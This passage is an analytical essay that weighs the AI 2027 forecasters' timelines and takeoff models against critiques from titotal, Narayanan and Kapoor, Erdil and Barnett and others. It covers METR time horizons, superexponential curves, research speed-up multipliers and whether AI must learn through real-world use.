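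The third argument was that moving from one-month to two-month tasks seems to take fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this for people and doubted it more for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples and tutorials for short jobs. The last argument was that an AI better than humans at everything should have an infinite horizon. The forecasters had not endorsed this argument and had written that it was unclear whether their definition of a horizon allowed for an infinite one.

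Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in a comment at the time, then at length in December 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Lifland concedes that his thinking on this point was underdeveloped when he published, but he now thinks 45% was too little weight to give superexponential growth, and he gives two reasons.

The first is a better version of the infinite-horizon argument. METR defines the length of a task by how long people take to do it, so an AI with an infinite horizon only has to succeed often enough at every task people can do, however long they take. Lifland asks what would happen if a company's own programmers worked 100 times faster. They could make 100 attempts at a task in the time allowed for one. If each attempt had only a 2% chance of working, they would succeed about 87% of the time, provided they could recognise a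 successful attempt. An AI like that would exceed the 80% success threshold on tasks of any length. If such an AI arrives after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must become infinite at that point, which can't happen on an exponential curve.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argues that a superhuman AI needs only a finite horizon, longer than any task one person could finish in a lifetime, and that an exponential curve can reach it. Lifland thinks a huge but finite horizon is less likely than an infinite one, though he doesn't rule it out. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that METR's task times come from the people who succeeded. If one person in 10,000 can do a job in an hour and an AI succeeds at such jobs 30% of the time, the AI's 50% horizon is below an hour, even though it is far better at those jobs than people are.

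Lifland's second reason is that short tasks mostly test many separate kinds of specialised knowledge, while very long tasks depend more on planning, breaking a problem into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Those skills carry over from one long task to another, and a single project uses them repeatedly, so a modest improvement in them should extend the horizon a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* similarly observes that a poor human coder can't write short programs or long ones, while a good one can write both.

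I think the infinite-horizon argument gives a decent reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually, but hardly any help with when.

The date depends almost entirely on when growth becomes faster than exponential. Lifland accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until just before a superhuman coder arrives, but he thinks such a sudden change is unlikely. His intuition, based on coding projects he has worked on, is that the speed-up becomes substantial when tasks take somewhere between weeks and months.

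### A start at 15 nanoseconds

On the forecasters' curve, the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the length of the first doubling and the 10% reduction, not on the starting horizon. titotal noted that an AI with a one-nanosecond horizon would still pass a trillion-year requirement before the end of 2029. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, cut the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in the middle of 2026.

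Lifland replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also make the initial doublings slower, because he thinks doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. If the doubling that begins at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the one before it took 5 months, the one before that 5.6, and so on. By the same rule, a doubling that begins at 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years.

This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but the forecast remains just as sensitive to the length of the first doubling and the percentage by which each later doubling shortens. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months with a 5% reduction per doubling, and after 30 months with a 15% reduction. The April 2025 model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run. Lifland added a range in his May update, which also let the speed-up begin partway along the curve.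 titotal welcomed the range but saw no justification for the delayed start.

### Running the model backwards

A model of a steady process should also give sensible results for the past, so titotal ran this one in reverse. The multiplier for AI's help with research fell to around 0.6 in 2022, and a value below 1 would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that they had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The superexponential curve also fit METR's earlier measurements badly. The exponential curve fit better, though titotal pointed out that it was not really exponential once the model added AI's help with research.

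The forecasters traced most of this to the coding error that had overstated how much AI helps on the way to the superhuman coder. With the error fixed, the multiplier stays above 1 and roughly matches estimates they collected from six people. The superexponential curve then fits the past much better, and the exponential curve fits the earliest models worse. Lifland says the good fit was largely luck, since he had not tested it before publishing. He also gives such tests limited weight because METR's record combines three sets of tasks with different properties. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, similarly thought in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

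Even a curve that fit past data well would do little to settle the date. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters, and they fit almost equally well. One was the forecasters' superexponential curve without AI's help with research, and it reached an infinite time horizon by 2030. The other accelerated more gently and reached a horizon of a few months by then. titotal then drew six curves, each based on a plausible argument about which data to trust, and endorsed none of them. Five reached the forecasters' thresholds between 2026 and 2035, and the sixth levelled off without reaching them. METR's long-run trend reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035.

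The forecasters liked this part of the critique and said it would have fitted well on their own blog, but they draw a different lesson from it than titotal does. titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little support and should look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that people can't avoid relying on some estimate. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is assuming something about how long legal careers will last, even if they never put a number on it. He thinks a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone, and that plans for extreme uncertainty should include plans for AI arriving early.

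The forecasters fixed the coding error and made other changes, some prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own. Together, these moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The biggest change, the May update's treatment of diminishing returns, accounted for 13 months. The forecasters paid both critics $500. They maintain that a 30% chance still makes 2027 a serious possibility. That is true, but a model whose median moves by more than two years under review should not have persuaded anyone of a particular year.

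titotal's complaint about presentation was that a graph on the *AI 2027* website did not show a curve from the model. Its caption had each doubling getting 15% easier, where the model used 10%. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo had nevertheless compared new AI systems with it and reported that the results agreed, although Kokotajlo added that it was too early to say. Lifland concedes that he should have plotted a real run of the model, which was on his list when time ran out. He later found that the graph had its own coding error as well.

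The forecasters add that the mistake understated their case, because the published curve was higher in 2025 than a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. New systems would have looked better compared with such a run. That seems right, but the forecasters also grant that the new results were mostly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling, and gave little evidence about whether each doubling was taking less time than the last.

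*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models, finds that the field lacks, among other things, independent validation of influential forecasting models. In this case, a physicist did this validation in their spare time.

### The revised model

The AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of December 2025. It keeps the time-horizon method and drops the RE-Bench part of the other method, which Lifland agreed had served little purpose. Users can still add a gap between the required horizon and a real superhuman coder, but the model no longer breaks that gap into components. It also treats skill at choosing experiments separately from skill at coding. The simulation starts in 2012, so anyone can compare its results for the early years with what happened.

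The new model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power needed to match a given AI using the training methods of a fixed reference year, so both better algorithms and more chips count as progress. The old model used a cruder measure, months of progress at the 2024 rate. Lifland told AXRP that he doesn't extrapolate by calendar year because companies can't keep increasing their spending on chips and their research staff at the recent pace. Without a breakthrough in automation, progress should slow within a few years, but it could speed up if AI takes over much of the research, so the same curve can give quite different dates.

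Lifland now gives superexponential growth about a 90% chance, though he is very uncertain how strong it is. His median estimate is that each doubling takes 92% as much progress as the one before, with progress measured in tenfold increases of effective compute. To choose that figure, he first estimated how hard various jumps would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for the model. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks implied 93%. Comparing weeks with years implied 70%, which fitted the past poorly and seemed too aggressive.

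Small changes to this percentage have large effects. If each doubling takes 92% as much progress as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 times the progress needed for the first doubling, compared with 10 times at the old 90%. At 70% it takes only 3.3 times. Lifland's intuition is also that the curve bends gently at first and sharply later, but he found no equally simple formula that fitted this better, so he kept the constant percentage. He told AXRP that the method's two biggest limitations are the difficulty of setting this shape and people's wild disagreement about how capable a superhuman coder has to be.

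The revision answers titotal's complaints about errors and untested behaviour better than the complaint about justification. The central number still comes mainly from one forecaster's sense of how hard long projects are, and only slightly from past data. One reader of the December reply, who works on AI safety, thought it more likely than not that AI would need at least one further breakthrough in long-term agency. No smooth curve accounts for that possibility, and nobody knows how long such a breakthrough would take.

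### Where METR's tasks run out

Better measurements could in principle show which curve is right. METR plots an AI's success rate against how long the tasks take people, fits a falling S-shaped curve and reads off the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. This works well when the AI passes most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. But METR's longest tasks took people only about 30 hours. Once an AI passes many of those, the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond them. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

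That limit is too low to tell the two curves apart. The forecasters need the horizon at 80% success, which in METR's data is about a fifth of the horizon at 50%, so a 16-hour result corresponds to roughly 3 hours on their scale. With the original settings, the exponential curve gets from 15 minutes to 3 hours in about 16.5 months and the superexponential curve in about 14.5. That two-month difference is well within the uncertainty about the doubling time. The curves diverge widely only at horizons of weeks, months and years, where METR has no tasks.

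Individual results are hard to interpret even below the limit. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. That implies a doubling time of about 7 months when measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in line with the slow trend. The AI Futures Project also calculated the doubling time from the publication of the forecast in April and got about 4 months, but it counted April to August as 3.2 months. The correct interval gives a doubling time of a little over 5 months.

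The shape of METR's S-curve may still provide some evidence. If Lifland is right that general skill at long projects drives the speed-up, AI's success rate should start to fall less steeply with task length. He told AXRP that this did not seem to be happening yet. However, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* claims that 50% horizons are already growing superexponentially, at least for some kinds of work. The post describes well-specified software jobs in which an AI can keep testing and correcting its output, and reports that AIs still struggle where they need good judgement. Horizons may therefore follow different curves for different kinds of work, and a superhuman coder would need to do the slower kind too.

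Longer tasks would help, but someone has to time people doing them. A single task at the ten-year horizon in Lifland's original forecast would take a programmer a decade. The forecasters describe how METR could extend its collection to tasks that long, but say this would be impractical.

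## Would automated AI research compound within a year?

A superhuman coder could not run an AI laboratory by itself, because people would still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results. AI 2027 allows nine months to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that far outperforms people at every cognitive task. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain this pace by starting with a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimating how long each later milestone would take.

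They assume the company gets no more computing power for training, so all progress has to come from software, which here means the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI. Recursive self-improvement should work fastest in software, because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. Extra chips would speed up progress further.

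### From decades to months

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long the company's human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help. They then estimate the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster the research goes with AI than without it. Dividing the human-only time by the multiplier gives the calendar time.

| Gap | Human-only time (80% range) | Progress multiplier, start to end | Median calendar time |
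|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Four years of human research at five times the speed would take about ten months. But the AIs improve along the way, raising the multiplier from 5 to 25, which cuts the time to just under five months. The 15% chance of no gap lowers the median a little further. By the same arithmetic, 19 years of human research would take less than four months, and 95 years would take two months.

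On these medians, 118 years of human research takes about ten months. If the multiplier stayed at the superhuman coder's 5 throughout, the same research would take nearly 24 years. Most of the speedup therefore depends on how good the later AIs are at research.

The multiplier compares researchers who have AI with researchers who don't, when both face the same problems at the same time. A multiplier of 25 doesn't mean that software improves 25 times as fast as it did in 2024, because by then the easy improvements are gone. Lifland told AXRP that the original timelines model wrongly assumed that doubling the speed of research would double the speed of software progress, which made the superhuman coder arrive too early. In his extreme example, an AI that speeds up research a millionfold would still achieve very little if algorithms were already close to perfect. The takeoff forecast avoids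 this problem because its estimates of how long each step would take humans without AI already include the growing difficulty. That is partly why the estimates lengthen from 4 years to 19 and then 95.

The four-year estimate combines guesses about what a superhuman coder would still lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that it would already have the research skills, or nearly have them. They give a 25% chance that it would need new training exercises, which people could build in about two years and which would take no more computing power to run than the old ones. They give a 30% chance that the new exercises would need much more computing power, and a 30% chance of a scientific obstacle, such as an AI that needs too many examples to learn from. They allow about five years for each of the last two cases.

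Kokotajlo and Lifland get the 19 years from a formula. They suppose that the field will have done 10 years' worth of research, at its 2025 rate, when AI matches the company's median researcher, and will need 5 more years' worth to produce a superhuman AI researcher. The total grows from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. They define the next milestone as twice as large a jump, so they apply the factor twice. That gives 15 × 1.5², or about 34 years' worth of research, which is 19 more than the 15 already done. If the first jump took 10 years' worth of research instead of 5, the factor would be 2 and the next gap would be 60 years.

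Lifland considers the human-only times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask anyone about them. The forecast's range reflects this uncertainty, with a median date for superintelligence of April 2028 but an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the million-year figure in the table is probably too high, though they can imagine software progress slowing that much if nobody adds chips. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

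The pace also depends on when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland points out that if it arrives early, advanced capabilities probably take less computing power and fewer new algorithms than people thought, so the remaining milestones should come quickly too. A forecaster who moves the superhuman coder into the 2030s should therefore expect slower progress afterward, rather than the same nine months starting later.

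### Where the 25-fold speed-up comes from

A superhuman AI researcher does the work of the best human researcher 30 times faster, and there are 30 times as many copies of it as human researchers. That is at least 900 times the labour of the human staff, yet Kokotajlo and Lifland expect software progress to speed up only 25-fold. Most of the difference is due to limited computing power. AI researchers learn largely by training models and looking at the results, and the chips limit how quickly they can do this, however fast they work.

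Kokotajlo and Lifland made the estimate in three ways. In one, they listed everything a superhuman researcher might improve, such as catching bugs before an experiment starts or getting the same result from a smaller one. They gave each improvement a factor and multiplied the factors to get 417. This felt too high to them, and they put little weight on it.

A more careful estimate begins by imagining that everyone at the company works 30 times faster with the same chips. Each hour of thinking then comes with only a thirtieth of the computing power. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies uses more computing power than safety research does. They extended the pattern to 22% for a thirtieth.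 The speed-up so far is 30 × 0.22, or about 7. They then made three adjustments:

- Multiply by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, who can plan each experiment more carefully and stop the failing ones early.
- Multiply by 2.5 because every AI would be as good as the company's best researcher.
- Cut the result roughly in half because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. Their range for this factor is 0.28 to 0.95, which they call a wild guess.

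The answer is about 26. The last method uses an earlier survey, in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined that every colleague had 30 copies, each working 30 times faster. Their estimates of how much AI progress would speed up ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to isolate the effect on software, since they attribute about half of current AI progress to more computing power. They then multiplied by 2.5, again to account for the quality of the researchers, and got about 24.

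Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two answers were so close, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both answers include the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes from estimates by eight of their friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median estimate was that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one whose researchers were all average for the company. Real companies have a mixture, so Kokotajlo and Lifland counted half of that gain on a multiplicative scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. Without this step, both methods would give a speed-up of about 10.

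The individual ranges are also wide. The forecasters' 90% range for the multiplier from the poll-based method is 8 to 139. If it is 8, and the next multiplier is scaled down in proportion, going from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher takes about 11 months instead of 4.

The later multipliers come from extrapolating beyond any human researcher. The same eight friends put the gap between the average and the best researcher at 3.25 times, counting only research taste. A superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best human. Since 3.25² is about 10, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by another 8 for superintelligence. They argue that research skill varies enormously between people and shows no sign of levelling off among the very best, so it would be a coincidence if the best living researcher were close to the limit.

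Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* breaks a 2,500-fold speed-up into four gains that multiply together. The AIs might choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each one, avoid the bugs that would have spoiled half of them, and run them on a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement, and the full speed-up requires all four at once.

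Kokotajlo and Lifland report some evidence that multiplying gains in this way gives too high a number. The five employees also estimated the separate effects of better debugging, smaller experiments and so on. Multiplied together, those estimates averaged 14, nearly three times the employees' direct answer of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute the gap to the short time the employees spent thinking about the question. They may be right, but the same problem could affect any list of factors, including their own.

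### When part of the work stays slow

Some critics think one slow task would be enough to prevent speed-ups like these. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up. If AI does 90% of the work of AI research 30 times faster, and the other 10% takes as long as before, a project that used to take 100 days takes 3 days for the fast part and 10 for the slow part. The total of 13 days is a speed-up of about 7.7 times. Even with infinitely fast AI, the slow part would still take 10 days, so the speed-up could not exceed 10 times.

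Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this objection treats research as a fixed list of tasks. An AI could also choose better experiments, so the company would need fewer of them. If it chose experiments that were ten times as informative, the company would learn ten times as much even if each experiment took as long to code and run as before.

This answers the strict version of the objection well, but it makes the whole forecast depend on research taste, as Lifland accepts. He told AXRP that in the forecasters' newer model, unlimited coding labour speeds up research by perhaps 15 times before computing power and taste hold it back, so a very fast intelligence explosion would have to come mostly from taste. He says nobody has publicly studied how quickly AI gains research taste as it becomes more capable. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up their ambitious ideas after small, weak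 experiments. That is not encouraging, though two papers can't establish a trend.

The other disputed bottleneck is computing power for experiments. The poll answers imply that cutting the number of chips by 90% would slow progress by much less than 90%. If progress were instead proportional to computing power, researchers who worked 30 times faster would gain nothing, because they would have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of work they did. The true relationship could lie anywhere between these, and an informal poll of six people is weak evidence of where.

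Kokotajlo and Lifland give other reasons to think researchers matter a lot. Companies pay their best people enormous salaries, and AI models at a given cost keep getting better, although this is partly because companies train small models to imitate large ones. The salaries show that talent is scarce at today's ratio of researchers to chips. They are weaker evidence about a company with 900 times the labour and the same number of chips, because labour would be its least scarce resource.

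Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* adds that training a new AI can take months. If each generation took three months to train, nine months would allow only three generations, however quickly the researchers thought of improvements. Forethought counts training time and the fixed number of chips as the two main obstacles to an intelligence explosion, but still thinks that AI able to fully automate its own development could produce dramatically better AI within months.

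### Better researchers against harder problems

Bottlenecks limit how fast research goes at a given moment. Whether it keeps accelerating depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Economists have a standard growth model for this. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of capability a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

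growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work or wait for the same chips. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

When people do the research, L grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all the research, L grows with A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, the AIs keep improving but more and more slowly.

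With β = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.87 times as long as the last if λ = 1.2, and 1.23 times as long if λ = 0.7. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, would take in each case if the first doubling takes a month.

| λ, with β = 1 | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.1 months |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 months |
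| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 months |

A value of λ above 1 would be strange for human researchers, who get in each other's way. It could make sense for AIs if better software both makes each one smarter and allows more of them to run. But Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that a research project can only use a sudden, large increase in labour if someone has worked out how to divide up the work. Ways of coordinating many workers, such as Anthropic's teams of AI agents, have usually developed fast enough, but they may not keep up if the number of researchers grows extremely quickly.

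Forecasters usually quote the ratio λ/β, which they call r, so the dividing line is r = 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median assumptions imply an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report models AI takeoff with tools from economics, estimated r at 2 in 2022 and has since lowered his estimate to 1.2. Forethought finds that r is probably above 1. Erdil and his co-author Barnett think it is near or below 1 after accounting for experiments and data. If r starts above 1, they expect it to drop below 1 quickly, so AI research on a fixed supply of chips would improve software efficiency less than tenfold before slowing down.

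Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. Davidson mostly looks at how much less computing power new algorithms need to match an old AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland would rather look at how much more computing power old algorithms would need to match a new AI, which might be a far larger number. In their chess comparison, Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the best computer programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for such new abilities, but they don't think doubling is enough. They may be right, but they also say these gains are harder to measure than savings in computing power, so much of the difference between 1.2 and 4 is a matter of judgement.

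The value of r should also fall as software approaches whatever limit exists on its efficiency, and guesses about that limit vary widely. In GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, the default limit is 10,000 times today's efficiency, which allows about 13 doublings. Davidson's default is a trillion times, or about 40 doublings. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10,000 far too low.

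The forecasters' December 2025 model uses the same condition but writes it with M, the number of tenfold increases in research effort that come from one tenfold increase in software efficiency. Progress accelerates if M is greater than β. The modellers estimate β by simulating AI progress since the early 2010s. For M, they combine surveys about how much research taste varies within a company with data on how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other fields. This seems better than asking how many years people would need to invent superintelligence, since at least some of the inputs are based on past events.

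Lifland told AXRP that his median time from an automated coder to superintelligence is about two years, with an 80th percentile of around ten, so even with the new model, a one-year takeoff is not his central forecast. His estimate starts from an earlier point than the one in AI 2027, because an automated coder only has to replace the company's human programmers, without the thirtyfold advantages in speed and number. The original takeoff forecast was also closer to Kokotajlo's opinion than to Lifland's. But the new model lets the company add chips during takeoff, which should shorten the wait, and Lifland's median is still more than two and a half times the scenario's nine months.

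### Would automation arrive all at once?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research means proportionally more progress. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but they see little sign that the field is replacing its central ideas any faster. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has now dominated it for most of the past decade despite well-known limitations. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan lists this herding around popular ideas as a speed limit in slides published by the World Bank.

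The AI Futures Project accepts that AI research might one day stagnate through conformity, as any activity might, but says it currently seems to be going very fast. Its reply doesn't address what would happen if copies of a single AI did most of the research. Conformity could then get worse, since the copies would tend to find the same ideas promising. Kokotajlo and Lifland's discount for shared blind spots accounts for some of this effect, and at the low end of its range it removes nearly three-quarters of the speed-up.

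Narayanan and Kapoor also expect automation to keep increasing gradually. AI developers already rely heavily on AI, so they don't foresee a single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but it expects faster progress. It says its curves have no jumps but are still steep, and compares them to the face of Mount Everest.

Amdahl's law helps explain how a gradual rise in the share of automated work could speed up research sharply. If AI does half the work 30 times faster, research as a whole goes 1.9 times faster. The overall speedup is 7.7 times when AI does 90% of the work, about 23 times at 99%, and 30 times at 100%. Automating the last tenth of the work therefore adds more speed than automating the first 90%, so the modest effects of partial automation are a poor guide to the effects of full automation.

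The last tenth of the tasks may take a long time to automate. If AI companies automate the easy tasks first, the remaining tasks will be those that AI does worst, such as deciding what to study. Progress could then stay at several times the human rate for years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range of estimates allows for this, but their median estimate is that AI will take over the remaining tasks in a few months.

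Erdil and Barnett go further and suggest that AI might automate much ordinary work before it automates AI research, which requires a broad set of abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research requires these abilities, but expect it to be automated early because AI companies have the strongest incentive to automate it, plenty of data from their own work, and tasks that happen almost entirely on a computer. They add that coding has so far been one of the easiest jobs to automate. Erdil and Barnett also think most of AI's economic value will come from wide use, because research and development explains only about 20% of the growth in labour productivity. Even if they are right, the intelligence explosion could still happen, since it depends on how much AI research improves AI, not on the research's share of economic growth.

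Narayanan and Kapoor addressed recursive self-improvement most fully in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that it was not a crux for them, although Alexander had called it the forecasters' biggest disagreement with them. Even if it happens, they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because improving an AI's design would not remove the many obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI that lie outside the AI itself. They also think the field is nowhere close to it. They found many more unsolved research problems than they had expected, and they suspect that AI researchers are worse than other scientists at finding new paradigms.

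The AI Futures Project partly answered this in an earlier reply, arguing that external obstacles do little to stop AI companies from using AI in their own research, and that the companies already use their newest models this way. Those obstacles might still stop the research from producing superintelligence if, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, some of the necessary knowledge comes only from using AI in the world.

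Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for unsolved problems in their forecast. They give a 30% chance that a scientific obstacle separates the superhuman coder from the superhuman researcher, and think people would need 2 to 15 years to overcome it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there are many more such problems, people might need, say, 30 years. The step from coder to researcher would then take about three years instead of a few months, if AI sped up the work as much as the forecast assumes. It would take longer still if AI helped least with those problems, which seems likely if they require a new paradigm.

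Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that the self-improvement loop exists and that AI tools are abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs, but it denies that the loop will lead to a fast takeoff.

### The speed-up so far

In AI 2027's scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, so a week of research with AI achieves what would take a week and a half without it. Because Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of AI progress to computing power, overall progress would be only about 1.25 times as fast.

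To measure this directly, a company would have to do some of its research without AI. METR struggled to recruit developers who would work that way, which suggests that few researchers would agree to it. Lifland had hoped to base a future version of the forecast on measured speed-ups, and told AXRP it was "really sad" that they had become so hard to get.

The closest figures come from METR's May 2026 survey and are self-reported. Respondents reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. That range includes AI 2027's number, but it describes individuals' work, not a company's progress in algorithms, which also depends on the company's chips.

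As a rough calculation, suppose researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes that part three times faster, the median speed-up METR's respondents reported. Their work as a whole then goes 1.5 times faster. But they have no more chips than before, and with the compute adjustment Kokotajlo and Lifland used for their 25-fold estimate, software progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast. Better experiments or less waste could raise this figure, and it would be lower if respondents exaggerated their speed-up. A speed-up of 1.5 was plausible for early 2026, but these figures can't confirm it.

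The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original model did. The project says this is in significant part because it now expects AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automated. That is a substantial concession to the critics on partial automation, but it doesn't settle what happens after full automation, where the forecasters' case depends more on research taste than on coding.

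AI researchers disagree about this too. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Seventeen described roughly the path that AI 2027 takes, from help with programming to autonomous research, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven discussed computing power as a possible limit. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, often expecting ideas to be the harder part.

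Most of the researchers interviewed at leading AI companies saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong, though some also mentioned that firm believers often leave academia to join such companies. More sceptical participants said the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. These explanations could all be true, and the interviews don't establish how much each one contributes. The sample also wasn't random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most did not take part, so the results are better evidence of which arguments researchers find important than of how many researchers hold each view.

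One person at a leading company argued that the change was already under way and would stay gradual. Another thought it would speed up once models could reliably judge their own answers, because human time would then stop being a constraint. Lifland proposes testing how well AIs predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them, and how quickly they get better at this as their general abilities improve. The second view suggests that this would be more useful to measure than coding speed. A low rate of improvement would be strong evidence against a one-year takeoff, even if AI were writing all of a company's code.

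## Must AI learn from slow contact with the real world?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automated research could produce an AI that is good at every job, however fast the research went. They think AI has to learn many kinds of work by doing them, and that society will limit how much practice it gets. The argument in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute has four steps:

1. Developers can't easily simulate many of the tasks that matter most, such as driving in traffic.
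2. To become good at those tasks, an AI needs data from real use.
3. Mistakes in real use hurt people or cost money, so developers can expand it only gradually.
4. A company therefore can't finish a generally capable AI inside its laboratory.

### Chess in hours, driving in decades

Their main example contrasts a game-playing program with self-driving cars. AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with little more than the rules. Each game produced data that improved its play, and better play produced more useful data. Within hours it played better than any human. Chess can be simulated exactly and losing a game did no harm, so the program could play as many games as its computers could run.

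Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which gave developers better data, which improved the software. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how far each round of driving could go beyond the last. Some problems also turned up only in use, including ones that probably nobody would have thought to simulate beforehand. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* mentions Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot in the middle of the night and kept honking at one another.

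The two figures aren't directly comparable. The few hours cover only AlphaZero's training run, which followed decades of research on game-playing programs, while the two decades cover the whole development of self-driving cars, including years when the underlying methods were much worse. Driving would probably still take much longer if both were timed from when the methods were ready, but we can't tell how much longer from these figures.

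Checking an ability also adds to the delay, beyond the time needed to acquire it. To be 95% confident that a car fails on fewer than one trip in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trips in a row without a failure. A simulator can supply some of those trips, but it may leave out the hazards that cause failures.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in ordinary office work. Narayanan wrote in his World Bank slides, "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing." Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. An AI may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each organisation, and privacy rules may stop companies from pooling what their AIs learn.

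Cotra and Narayanan discussed this argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, worries that AI companies will build very capable systems with little outside use. Narayanan told her that programmers won't always need to write special code for unusual cases, because he thinks AI can learn to handle them, but that much of this learning has to happen in real organisations doing real tasks. He also distinguished how hard data is to collect from how serious a mistake is. He found OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, more useful than agents that shop online, because a user can easily delete a bad paragraph but loses money on a wrong purchase.

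Few of these obstacles affect AI research itself, so the argument applies mainly to the scenario's last month, when an AI that is superhuman at AI research becomes superhuman at everything else. For that to happen, skills the AI learned in one kind of work must carry over to work it has hardly done. Second Thoughts suggests that the forecasters' side could argue that an AI superhuman at coding might have picked up general skills, such as planning and managing its own work, that let it learn other fields with little feedback.

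### AGI as a property of a system and its environment

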